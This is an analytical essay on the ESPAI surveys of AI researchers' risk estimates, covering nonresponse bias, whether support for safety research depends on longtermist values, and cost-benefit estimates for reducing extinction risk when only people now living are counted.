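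In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, an average of 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it. People most often skipped the question about when machines could replace AI researchers, but 90 percent still answered it. They had to answer the long-run question to continue.

AI Impacts calculated a worst case in which the 5 percent of respondents who left early were the 5 percent least concerned about AI. Out of every 100 people, the five with the lowest estimates would then be missing, and the true middle person would be about 45th from the bottom among the remaining 95. The estimate at that position is still 5 percent, and it would be the same even if another 5 percent of unconcerned people had skipped the question.

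The 2022 results are less secure. Of 738 respondents, 559 answered the long-run question, and 48 percent of those gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. If the other 179 would all have answered below 10 percent, the true share was 36 percent. That is close to the 38 percent recorded in 2023, so in the extreme case, people quitting the survey could explain the whole apparent fall in worry between the two years. The effect was probably smaller, since people also quit questionnaires out of boredom.

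The larger problem in both years is that many people did not answer the survey at all. In 2023, more than 15,000 of those invited never opened it, and 492 of the 3,270 who did open it answered nothing.

A low response rate like ESPAI's isn't unusual. Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26 percent but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10 percent. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a May 2024 survey that drew on authors from the same six venues as ESPAI and also offered about $50, but only 6.2 percent of those invited took part. ESPAI did well by these standards, but a survey can beat the usual response rate and still miss most of the people who disagree with its results.

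### The critics' case

Several researchers told Scientific American in 2024 that they thought the survey leaned toward alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective," and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything.

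Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey, as she usually does when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspected that the survey drew more junior researchers because it attracted people who had fewer emails to answer and people who were keen to be heard. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

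Dietterich's reason for declining is the most troubling for the results because it came from his opinions about the subject. If many other skeptics declined for similar reasons, the survey underrepresents skeptics. Mitchell's reason would matter only if busy, senior people think differently about extinction from everyone else. Van Erven did answer the 2023 survey, but people who share his regret may decline the next one.

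The critics also pointed to the organizers' ties to effective altruism. AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of the movement. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruism's campaigns on AI, said that some people in the field are uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk. Researchers who distrust effective altruists might be less likely than sympathizers to answer a survey from AI Impacts.

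Grace told the magazine that this criticism is hard to prevent. She said she had written at length about the counterarguments to AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. That is a fair reply to the charge that the organizers slanted the survey, but a researcher deciding whether to open an email is unlikely to know any of it.

Mitchell also complained that the organizers left out the main conferences on AI and ethics when deciding whom to invite. A higher response rate would not fix that omission. It is hard to guess what researchers who publish there would have said. Many might have dismissed the extinction questions and still asked for much more safety research, since half of the 2023 questionnaires listed work on bias as an example of such research.

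### What the invitation and the payment could prevent

The organizers tried to hide the topic from people deciding whether to take part. Their emails said the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Human extinction first came up on the survey's third page. So most of the 15,000 people who never opened the survey can't have been avoiding questions about extinction, unless they already knew what ESPAI was.

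Some recipients knew what the survey was. The emails named some of the organizers and their institutions and linked to earlier rounds. According to AI Impacts, the 2016 paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that recipients were increasingly likely to recognize the survey.

AI Impacts has some evidence that recognition made little difference. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Between 8 and 9 percent of recipients responded to each combination before the later reminders. Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the email at the same time. Similar response rates also don't guarantee that the same kinds of people responded, since a logo could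 attract some worried researchers and put off an equal number of unconcerned ones.

The 492 people who opened the survey and left are a separate case because they could see up to three pages of questions first. AI Impacts considers the possible bias from this group small. Yet if all 492 would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5 percent chance, including them would lower the share who gave 5 percent or more from 58 to 49 percent and put the median just below 5 percent. If only about 30 of them had answered 5 percent or more, the share would be back at half. Their absence alone therefore almost certainly didn't keep the median at 5 percent or above, but 58 percent is not far above half.

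The $50 payment came to almost $190 an hour, so it could attract people with no special interest in the topic. The organizers also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

Money appeals less to well-paid people, and most of those invited turned down the offer or never read it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* also had a low response rate, which suggests that $50 and a vague email don't guarantee a high one. ESPAI's rate may have been higher because it sent reminders, or because researchers had grown tired of surveys by the following spring, when the other survey went out. More worryingly, ESPAI's reputation may have attracted people who already cared about the subject.

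### Comparing those who answered with those who did not

The organizers also checked whether respondents resembled nonresponders. For random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonresponders, they searched public sources for each person's gender, region, citation count, PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry or academia. The table combines the differences they found with how different groups of respondents answered.

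| Group | Presence among respondents | Answers about bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common as among nonresponders | Same median as academics, 5% |
| Women | 66% as common as among nonresponders | Fewer extreme expectations, good or bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as average | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, against 58% overall |
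| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as average | Higher median for extinction-level outcomes, 10% |

The gaps in participation between groups are fairly large. About 12 percent of respondents worked in industry, compared with 20 percent of nonresponders. Grace and colleagues write in their abstract that "most groups responded at similar rates," which understates these gaps.

The gaps in who responded matter less than they might have, because the groups gave similar answers. Mitchell was right that prominent researchers took part less often, but giving more weight to the highly cited authors who did respond would slightly raise the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. More respondents from Asia would probably raise the estimates too. Women's less extreme expectations would have the opposite effect, but only about one in ten people in either sample were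 women.

The main exception is respondents who had worked in their current field for at least 20 years. Of these, 48 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of the whole sample. If researchers with this much experience were especially likely to ignore the survey, the overall figure is somewhat too high.

Comparing respondents with nonrespondents on the traits the organizers looked up cannot detect differences of opinion between people who share those traits. For example, two professors might have the same age, gender, country and number of citations, but one thinks talk of extinction is silly and deletes the email, while the other finds it interesting and answers.

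*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used a more thorough version of the method. Its survey team knew the field, publication rate, citation rate, academic age and earlier involvement with AI of everyone it contacted. The team used this information to estimate how likely each type of researcher was to respond, and gave more weight to answers from the types that seldom did. If one type responds 5 percent of the time and another 20 percent, each answer from the first counts roughly four times as much.

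To correct the result, reweighting also requires that, among people with the same known traits, those who responded and those who didn't would have given similar answers. The paper writes this condition as Y ⊥ S | X, where Y is a person's answer, S is whether the person responded, and X is the set of known traits. Earlier involvement with AI is probably a better clue to someone's opinions than gender or region, but the two professors could match on that as well.

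### Respondents who had hardly thought about it

AI Impacts' best evidence comes from asking respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent chose "a great deal," defined in the survey as having a particular interest in the topic. Among those who chose "very little" or "a little," which meant the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median probability given to an extinction-level outcome was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents.

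The 5 percent median doesn't depend on committed campaigners, because people who can barely remember thinking about a subject are unlikely to take a survey to promote their views on it. Campaigners were probably more eager to respond, though. AI Impacts recalls that a handful of people wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation.

There is also a limit to how much the most interested group could have affected the result on the long-run question. Even if everyone who reported a particular interest gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, about 53 percent of the other respondents would still have given 5 percent or more.

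However, removing enthusiasts from the sample doesn't add the missing skeptics. Dietterich and Mitchell have presumably thought a lot about how AI will affect society, and neither took part. If many other thoughtful skeptics also didn't take part, the respondents who had thought little about the subject can't represent them. Those respondents may also have had no settled opinion, which would have made them especially open to the hints in the question.

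### How different the nonresponders would have to be

None of these checks can tell us what the nonresponders think. But it is possible to calculate how far their views would have to differ from the respondents' to change the main results. The share of everyone contacted who hold a given view is

P = r × p + (1 − r) × q

where r is the response rate, p is the share of respondents who hold the view, and q is the unknown share of nonresponders who hold it.

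In 2023 the response rate was 15 percent, and 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The formula becomes

P = 0.15 × 0.58 + 0.85 × q = 0.087 + 0.85q

The median for everyone contacted is below 5 percent if P, the share of them who would give 5 percent or more, is below 0.5. This happens when q is less than (0.5 − 0.087) ÷ 0.85, or about 49 percent.

Seventy percent of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority. With a 15 percent response rate, that view would lack majority support among everyone contacted if fewer than about 46 percent of nonrespondents shared it, because (0.5 − 0.15 × 0.70) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.46.

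| Share of nonresponders who hold the view | Everyone contacted: at least 5% for extremely bad outcomes | Everyone contacted: more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 62% |
| 50% | 51% | 53% |
| 40% | 43% | 45% |
| 20% | 26% | 28% |
| 0% | 9% | 11% |

The two thresholds are close together, but the respondents are much further from one than from the other. Nonresponders would need to be about 9 points less worried than respondents to bring the median below 5 percent. That could easily be true, since the researchers with 20 years in their field differed from the full sample by about as much. The median was 2 percent in a 2019 poll of similar people by Zhang's team.

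If a minority of nonresponders declined because they objected to the research, that could be enough to change the median. In 2024 the organizers let people who declined say why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands invited did, and two of them gave objections to the research among their reasons. One was concerned that it would help campaigns to slow AI down, and the other that long-term risks would take attention from "systemic problems." Suppose that in 2023 some nonresponders had similar objections and would all have answered below 5 percent, while the rest would have answered like the respondents. The median would fall below 5 percent once the objectors made up about one in six nonresponders, which is also their share of the 12 people who gave reasons in 2024. AI Impacts doubts that even one in ten nonresponders had such motives, and 12 explanations are far too few to settle the question.

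A median just below 5 percent might be 3 or 2 percent, however, and few people would see the danger differently because of that. At most 36 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of exactly zero, and the median for everyone surveyed would fall to zero only if more than half of the nonresponders would have given that answer.

Support for safety research has a wider margin. The majority would disappear only if nonresponders were about 24 points less supportive than respondents. That would make them less supportive than the respondents of 2016, when the subject was much less familiar and 49 percent wanted safety research to have more priority. A gap that large is possible if many skeptics avoided the survey, but the comparison of respondents with nonresponders shows no sign of one.

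The last row of the table assumes that no nonresponder would have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Even then, about 9 percent of everyone contacted did, or roughly 1,600 people who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year. AI Impacts writes that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and these responses contradict that claim no matter how large the nonresponse bias is. If every nonresponder would have given 5 percent or more, the share would be 94 percent. Narrowing the range of 9 to 94 percent requires a judgment about who ignored the email.

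### Asking the people who stayed away

After their poll of 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom tried going back to nonresponders to ask what they thought, as they explain in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the online version of a 2016 paper. They worried that people who found human-level machines unlikely, or thought the idea confused, would refuse to answer. A keynote speaker at one of the conferences they polled had told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

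Müller and Bostrom picked 28 nonresponders at random, 11 from that conference and 17 from the most-cited authors in AI, and pressed them by personal email to reply. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level machines earlier than that group's mean and median. The one from the conference expected them earlier than that group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that nonresponders expected slower progress, though they admit three answers are too few for confidence. They also compared only dates, not how dangerous the nonresponders thought such machines would be. The 25 people who still did not reply may have been the strongest skeptics.

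AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. Suppose the organizers chose 500 authors at random, offered each of them $500, and got answers from 45 percent instead of 15. About 150 of those 225 respondents would have turned down $50. If the larger group answered like the usual respondents, the overall median would fall below 5 percent only if fewer than 43 percent of the remaining nonresponders, rather than 49 percent, would give an answer of at least 5 percent.

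The experiment would cost about $112,000, slightly more than the roughly $100,000 the organizers report spending on payments for a whole round. With only 150 newcomers, the margin of sampling error on their answers would be at least 8 points either way, nearly as large as the 9-point difference that would determine whether the median stays at 5 percent.

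## Whether the respondents' priorities rest on longtermist values

Suppose nonresponse did little damage and the published answers fairly represent the field. Someone could then argue as follows:

1. Most AI researchers give extinction-level outcomes a chance too large to ignore.
2. Most want society to give AI safety research more priority.
3. Most are not longtermists.
4. They want more safety research because of the risk of extinction.
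5. So people can prioritize reducing that risk without being longtermists.

The surveys directly support the first two steps. The third is probably true, though ESPAI didn't ask about moral views. The fourth is the weakest, because ESPAI didn't ask respondents why they wanted more safety research.

The conclusion is also fairly modest, because a poll can show that people without longtermist values hold a view, but not that the view makes sense. Someone might favor safety research because they misunderstand the danger or overestimate what the research can achieve.

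### Three majorities that may not overlap

Each of the first three steps is about "most" researchers, but the three majorities can consist largely of different people. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, and 70 percent of those asked wanted more priority for safety research. These shares add up to 128 percent, so at least 28 percent of respondents must have held both views, give or take a few points for sampling error. If the two answers were unrelated, about 41 percent would have held both.

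If at most a tenth of the respondents were longtermists, then at least 18 percent of all respondents were non-longtermists who saw a substantial risk and wanted more safety research. The true share is probably a good deal higher.

But a number on a questionnaire may not express a belief. In *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argues that most machine-learning researchers have no belief that a probability of AI catastrophe would describe well. They will write down a number if someone asks, but it isn't really "their" probability. If that is right, the argument fails at its first step, because "5 percent" can't be their reason for wanting safety research.

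Some respondents probably give numbers that mean nothing to them, since the wording of a question can change the answer so much. This can be tested, because meaningless numbers shouldn't predict people's other answers.

### How many respondents could be longtermists

None of the surveys of AI researchers described so far reports how many of its respondents were longtermists or effective altruists. The organizers of the 2022 forecasting tournament came closest by asking about attendance at effective altruism meetups, but not all of their experts studied AI.

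Other teams have studied different values among AI scientists. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) considered values alongside media use and professional background. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a later survey by Bao's team, which examined whether AI scientists' views of risk were linked to their political ideology, their deference to scientific authority and the news they followed. Political ideology is a poor substitute for a question about longtermism, since people on both the left and the right may or may not care about distant generations.

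#### An upper limit from interest in the topic

Most of the evidence on this question is indirect. The ESPAI organizers did not select respondents for any moral view, and only 10.3 percent of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts uses this figure as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents in the AI safety community, because its members would surely report a particular interest in the subject.

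The same reasoning works less well for longtermists. A longtermist who studies computer vision might worry mainly about climate change or engineered viruses and have given little thought to smarter-than-human machines. And many people who are especially interested in such machines are presumably not longtermists, since their interest may come from what the machines would do to jobs or elections.

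The 10.3 percent figure doesn't have to be accurate, however. Let L be the share of respondents who are longtermists, and suppose that every one of them wanted more safety research. The share of everyone else who wanted more is then

(0.70 − L) ÷ (1 − L)

| Longtermists among respondents | Smallest possible share of the others who wanted more safety research |
|---|---|
| 10% | 67% |
| 20% | 63% |
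| 30% | 57% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% |

So a majority of the non-longtermists wanted more safety research unless longtermists made up at least 40 percent of respondents. Reaching that share would require counting as longtermists nearly all of the 1,113 people (41 percent of those who answered the long-run question) who had given the topic "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought. But "a lot" meant only having thought enough to have one's own views.

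People who had thought more about the subject did not supply most of the high risk estimates either, although one of Grace and colleagues' tables suggests otherwise. In that table, 71 percent of these 1,113 people gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, and 41 percent gave extremely good outcomes more than 10 percent. But another table puts this group's median for extremely bad outcomes at only 5 percent, which is impossible if 71 percent of them answered above 10.

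Someone probably swapped the 71 and the 41. A figure of 41 percent would fit well with the 34 percent among people who had thought little and the 38 percent in the whole sample. If it were 71 percent, almost none of the roughly 970 remaining respondents could have given extremely bad outcomes a chance of 10 percent or more.

#### What researchers' other answers suggest

In Field's survey of 111 experts, 42 percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. A longtermist would be unlikely to agree, because longtermists hold that a disaster matters about as much in three centuries as in three decades. Some of the 42 percent may have meant only that it was too early to do useful work, which a longtermist could accept. Still, the result suggests that many experts care less about a danger when it is further off.

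Field also asked whether some AI systems, now or in the future, may be "moral patients," meaning beings whose welfare people should care about for their own sake. Of the respondents, 57 percent agreed and 21 percent disagreed. Their answers had little connection with their beliefs about risk, so willingness to extend moral concern beyond living humans did not go along with worry about catastrophe in this sample. But the question did not ask about longtermism, and the few safety researchers in the sample agreed more strongly that AI systems may be moral patients than the academics or the people in industry did.

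The University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues provides another rough check on whether respondents hold longtermist values. A longtermist who could name only one worry about AI would probably choose extinction, loss of control or something similar, and at most 8.4 percent of respondents gave such an answer. Another 3.9 percent named the concentration of power, which worries some longtermists because a permanent dictatorship could ruin the far future. Most of the other answers concerned harms to people alive today. A large majority of respondents also worried that AI would hurt some members of the public more than others.

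Karanam, who read all the answers, thinks the language of existential risk has grown from "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into a more mainstream way of thinking about AI. If so, researchers may have picked up the concern without the moral philosophy that once usually came with it. Karanam offers fairly little evidence, mainly that similar shares of academics and industry researchers named existential risk.

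The number of longtermists also depends on how the term is defined. Nearly everyone cares about future generations to some extent, so if "longtermist" covered everyone who gives future people some weight, step 3 would be false. The usual definition requires the far future to be a key moral priority, so wanting one's grandchildren to inherit a livable world is not enough. Under that definition, all the available evidence suggests that longtermists are a small minority of AI researchers.

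### Whether fear of extinction is the reason

ESPAI defined safety research so broadly that respondents could want more of it for many reasons, and some must have had reasons other than a high estimated chance of extremely bad outcomes. Since 70 percent wanted more safety research and only 58 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, at least 12 percent of respondents wanted more research while giving those outcomes less than a 5 percent chance. Some of them may have thought that a 2 percent chance was reason enough, but others probably didn't have extinction in mind.

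Field's results suggest the same. At least about a fifth of his respondents agreed both that AGI was too far away to worry about and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They probably took "catastrophic risks" to mean something that less advanced AI could cause. One respondent complained that people imagine catastrophe coming from rogue AI, when it could come from harms to society that slowly accumulate, such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

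Respondents may also prioritize safety research because AI systems are unreliable. In the University College London survey, 4.0 percent of answers were about AI's errors and other limits on its performance, and 3.8 percent were about the difficulty of explaining what AI systems do. Each was more common than existential risk, and safety research could help with both. AI Impacts reports that some ESPAI respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in written comments, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about these other issues.

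Extinction could still be one reason among several. A person can want safety research both because of deepfakes and because AI might kill everyone. The argument doesn't require extinction to be the only reason, but it does require that some non-longtermists would want less safety research if they thought extinction was impossible.

#### The link between risk estimates and priority

If fear of extinction affects how much safety research people want, respondents who gave extinction a higher probability should have been more likely to answer "more" or "much more." Grace and colleagues report the totals for each question but not how individuals' answers to the two questions were related.

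The survey's organizers published the anonymized answers, which could show whether the respondents' priorities rest on longtermist values. Everyone who completed the survey got both the long-run question and one about extinction-level outcomes, so almost all of the 1,329 people who answered the question on safety research also gave two estimates of the danger. The organizers also asked everyone how much they had thought about smarter-than-human machines.

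An analyst could group these people by their answers to the long-run question and compare how many in each group answered "much more." With 1,329 people, the analyst could usually detect a correlation as weak as about 0.08. The three extinction-level questions would have to be analyzed separately, because each went to a different random group. According to AI Impacts, people were assigned questions at random, with no correlation between stages of the questionnaire, so about 660 of the 1,329 should have received the general question and about 330 each of the other two.

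The analyst could then exclude everyone who had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. If estimates and priority were still linked, committed campaigners couldn't be responsible for the link, and it would be hard to attribute to longtermism.

A positive correlation still wouldn't prove that fear of extinction was why respondents wanted more safety research. People who worry about many things might give high extinction estimates and want more safety research without one causing the other. The ratings of the eleven scenarios would help test this. If worry about deepfakes predicted support for safety research as well as the extinction estimate did, general unease would be the better explanation. This comparison would work only for people who received both questions, which would be about half of the 1,329 if the two came at different stages of the questionnaire.

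Finding no correlation would be more informative. It would suggest that researchers wanted safety research for other reasons, or that the numbers they gave didn't reflect their real beliefs, and either would badly weaken the argument.

Field provides the closest published evidence. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself were more likely to agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those who considered the risks overstated tended to want AGI sooner. So these experts' beliefs about the danger were related to what they wanted done about it. But he asked respondents to rate their agreement on a five-point scale rather than estimate probabilities, and he didn't ask how much priority society should give to safety research.

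### Other reasons to answer "more"

Field's results don't support the idea that respondents wanted more safety research because some of the money would go to them. If this were the main reason, we would expect academics, who depend on grants, to be keener on safety work than people with company salaries, but they were slightly less keen. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics gave an average of 2.29 to the statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, compared with 1.86 for people in industry. This difference is weak evidence because only about 18 respondents were from industry.

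ESPAI respondents probably weren't anxious to look responsible, even though few people like to say that society should have less safety. They filled in an online form that promised anonymity, and many gave answers that might sound careless. Thirty-eight percent preferred faster AI progress, and 55 percent thought that misunderstandings of AI research largely or almost entirely explained people's concerns about future risks.

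Researchers may also want more of almost any research with a worthy purpose. The University College London team asked how governments should change their funding for AI in several areas. Researchers clearly favored health care and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. So they don't want more of everything, but safety research may benefit from the same goodwill as medical research. ESPAI had no comparison question that would show how much of the 70 percent comes from that goodwill.

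Professional duty seems to deserve more attention than any of these. Two-thirds of the respondents to that survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. A researcher who thinks this way might want more safety research for the same reason that a chemist wants better disposal of laboratory waste, without having compared safety research with any other cause. That reason would not depend on longtermism, but it also wouldn't show that preventing extinction should take priority over fighting malaria.

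### The opposite reading

One could also take the surveys as evidence that people need longtermist values to prioritize extinction risk, since ordinary researchers gave outcomes as bad as extinction a 5 percent chance and still did not put the problem first. Only about a third thought Russell's alignment problem was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and very few named extinction as their greatest worry. The people who do put this risk first are often effective altruists. The critics in Scientific American say the movement's preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts society from discrimination, privacy and labor rights.

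This reading has the same weakness as the original argument, because nobody asked ESPAI respondents to rank causes. A researcher who didn't call alignment the most valuable problem in AI may still think it matters more than anything outside AI. Someone might also put the risk at 5 percent and not treat it as urgent because they think nothing useful can be done yet, the danger is a century away, or other people are better placed to work on it, or because they don't really believe their own number. Their moral values would be the likely explanation only if they believed the number, thought the danger was close and preventable, and still ranked it low.

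Polls of the general public give some evidence that concern about extinction risk from AI doesn't depend on longtermist values. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent of the public agreed with the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), while 26 percent disagreed. Longtermists are presumably rare among the public, so it would be very surprising if they made up most of those who agreed.

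Rethink Priorities found that the most common reason people gave for disagreeing was that other priorities were more important, which 36 percent of them mentioned. Climate change came up especially often. These people compared AI with other causes and ranked it lower. Those who agreed with the statement may not have compared anything, since agreeing takes no effort and doesn't require anyone to give up money for another cause.

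### A survey that would settle the question

A decisive survey would record each respondent's moral views, estimate of the risk and ranking of causes. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) provides a small precedent, with two surveys of 98 and 86 AI researchers that covered existential risk, economic inequality, and oppression and discrimination. But all of these were harms from AI, and the respondents were volunteers. A better survey would invite every author it could reach from the leading conferences, as ESPAI did in 2023, and include causes unrelated to AI.

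Survey designers could learn more from two concrete questions than from asking "Are you a longtermist?", because many people don't know the word and others dislike its associations. They could ask respondents whether they would rather prevent a million deaths this year or a million deaths in the year 2500. They could also ask how much worse a disaster that kills everyone would be than one that kills 99 percent of humanity.

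Both choices are necessary because they measure different values. Someone might care as much about people in 2500 as about people today, yet see no loss in future people never existing. That person would rank the two sets of deaths equally but consider total extinction only slightly worse than the death of 99 percent. The longtermist case for preventing extinction depends mostly on the second judgment.

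The survey's risk question should ask about extinction alone, not disempowerment, and set a deadline within the lifetimes of most people now living. To show their priorities, respondents could divide an extra $1 billion among preventing extinction from AI, reducing AI's everyday harms, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and malaria. They should do this twice, the second time assuming that every cause could use the money equally well. Without the second division, a respondent who thinks AI extinction is the worst danger but that money can't reduce it would look like someone who doesn't care about it.

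The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Non-longtermists with low risk estimates | Non-longtermists with high risk estimates | Longtermists with high risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high risk is enough | Rarely put AI extinction first | Often put it first | Often put it first |
| Longtermism is necessary | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| Other reasons decide | About the same as the other groups | About the same | About the same |

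Even a clear pattern would leave some doubt about cause and effect. Longtermists may read more about extinction and raise their estimates as a result, and people who already favor a cause may exaggerate the danger to justify it. To address this, an experiment could ask respondents, after the first ranking, to suppose that a reliable forecast put the chance of extinction from AI within fifty years at 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, with the figure assigned at random. They would then divide the money again. If non-longtermists who received the 10 percent figure gave far more to preventing extinction than those who received 0.1 percent, the size of the risk would explain the difference.

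Telling people to assume a number should work better than trying to persuade them. Field had his respondents read one of four texts, including one by Russell and one that didn't mention existential risk, and any change in their opinions was too small to distinguish from chance.

A survey with 1,300 responses would be large enough. If a tenth of the respondents were longtermists, the margin of error for those 130 people would be roughly 9 points. The more important group is non-longtermists who see a substantial risk. If they were as common as the 2023 answers imply, there would be at least 620 of them, with a margin of about 4 points. AI Impacts got 2,778 responses in 2023, so with a similar turnout it could add the moral questions and the ranking to its next questionnaire and give them to a random half of the respondents.

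## What a 5 percent risk implies if only people now living count

Suppose someone accepts the researchers' median estimate of 5 percent but gives no weight to future generations. How highly they should rank AI risk then depends on how many living people it threatens and how many lives the same money could save elsewhere.

As Lewis (2018) explains in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, the usual case for preventing extinction assumes that creating a person who has 50 happy years is just as good as giving 50 more happy years to someone who already exists. Many people reject this assumption. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for particular people. In the strictest version, only people alive today count, so their unborn grandchildren don't. Few people are that strict, so an argument that works even on this version should persuade most non-longtermists.

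### From a percentage to a number of lives

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. A 5 percent chance that all of them die amounts to 410 million expected deaths (0.05 × 8.2 billion). Either everyone would die or nobody would, but expected deaths allow a comparison with risks whose death tolls vary less. Research that cut the risk by one hundredth, from 5 percent to 4.95 percent, would save 4.1 million lives in expectation. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, expected deaths fall to 31 million, and the same proportional cut would save about 312,000 lives in expectation.

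These figures are too high, partly because the 5 percent includes permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. If half of the 5 percent is extinction, the 4.1 million falls to 2.05 million. The superforecasters' figure doesn't need this correction because it covers only extinction.

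The catastrophe might also come after many of today's people have died of other causes. Bostrom puts the average remaining life at about 40 years. If the danger is spread evenly over the next century, about 40 percent of today's population, on average, would still be alive when a catastrophe came. That lowers the 2.05 million to 820,000. Those people would also be older and have fewer years left to lose, as a commenter pointed out under Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022). If most of the danger falls in the next twenty years, this correction is much smaller.

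Nobody knows how much it would cost to cut the risk by one hundredth, but we can calculate the most it could cost and still save lives as cheaply as a very good charity. Lifland uses an estimate from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that global health programs such as handing out bednets save a life for about $4,500.

| Assumptions | Lives saved by cutting the risk by one hundredth | Highest cost that matches $4,500 per life |
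|---|---|---|
| 5%, all extinction, immediate | 4.1 million | $18 billion |
| 5%, half extinction, immediate | 2.05 million | $9.2 billion |
| 5%, half extinction, spread over a century | 820,000 | $3.7 billion |
| 0.38%, immediate | 312,000 | $1.4 billion |
| 0.38%, spread evenly until 2100 | about 170,000 | about $0.8 billion |

### What a government would pay

Governments pay far more than $4,500 to save a life. US agencies use the "value of a statistical life," which they base on what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death.

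In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these give about a 17 percent chance of at least one such disaster, or 1.85 percent per decade. On these estimates, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

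They then propose measures that include vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They estimate that these measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American would pay about $1,200 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 1,800.

At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley reduce this to $646 billion by assuming the benefit comes only after ten years and discounting it by 7 percent a year. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion. The measures therefore pass the test even if future generations are not counted.

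The weakest part of the argument is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the true reduction were below about 0.08 points, the benefits to living Americans would no longer cover the cost on these assumptions. Their best guess is 0.5 points. With that and less cautious choices for the other figures, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

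AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the total, so the measures as a whole could be worth their cost even if the AI part were useless. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it cuts the chance of catastrophe this decade by about 0.002 percentage points. A 5 percent risk spread over a century is about 0.5 percent per decade, so the research would have to remove about 0.4 percent of the risk, or about 0.8 percent if only half the risk is of extinction. On the superforecasters' estimate, it would have to remove about 4 percent. The first requirement seems easy to meet, but the second is a lot to expect of a field that can't yet measure its effect on the risk.

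#### Jones's economic model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) reaches much larger sums. Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

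How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of average consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years. If all three factors have values that Jones considers low, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

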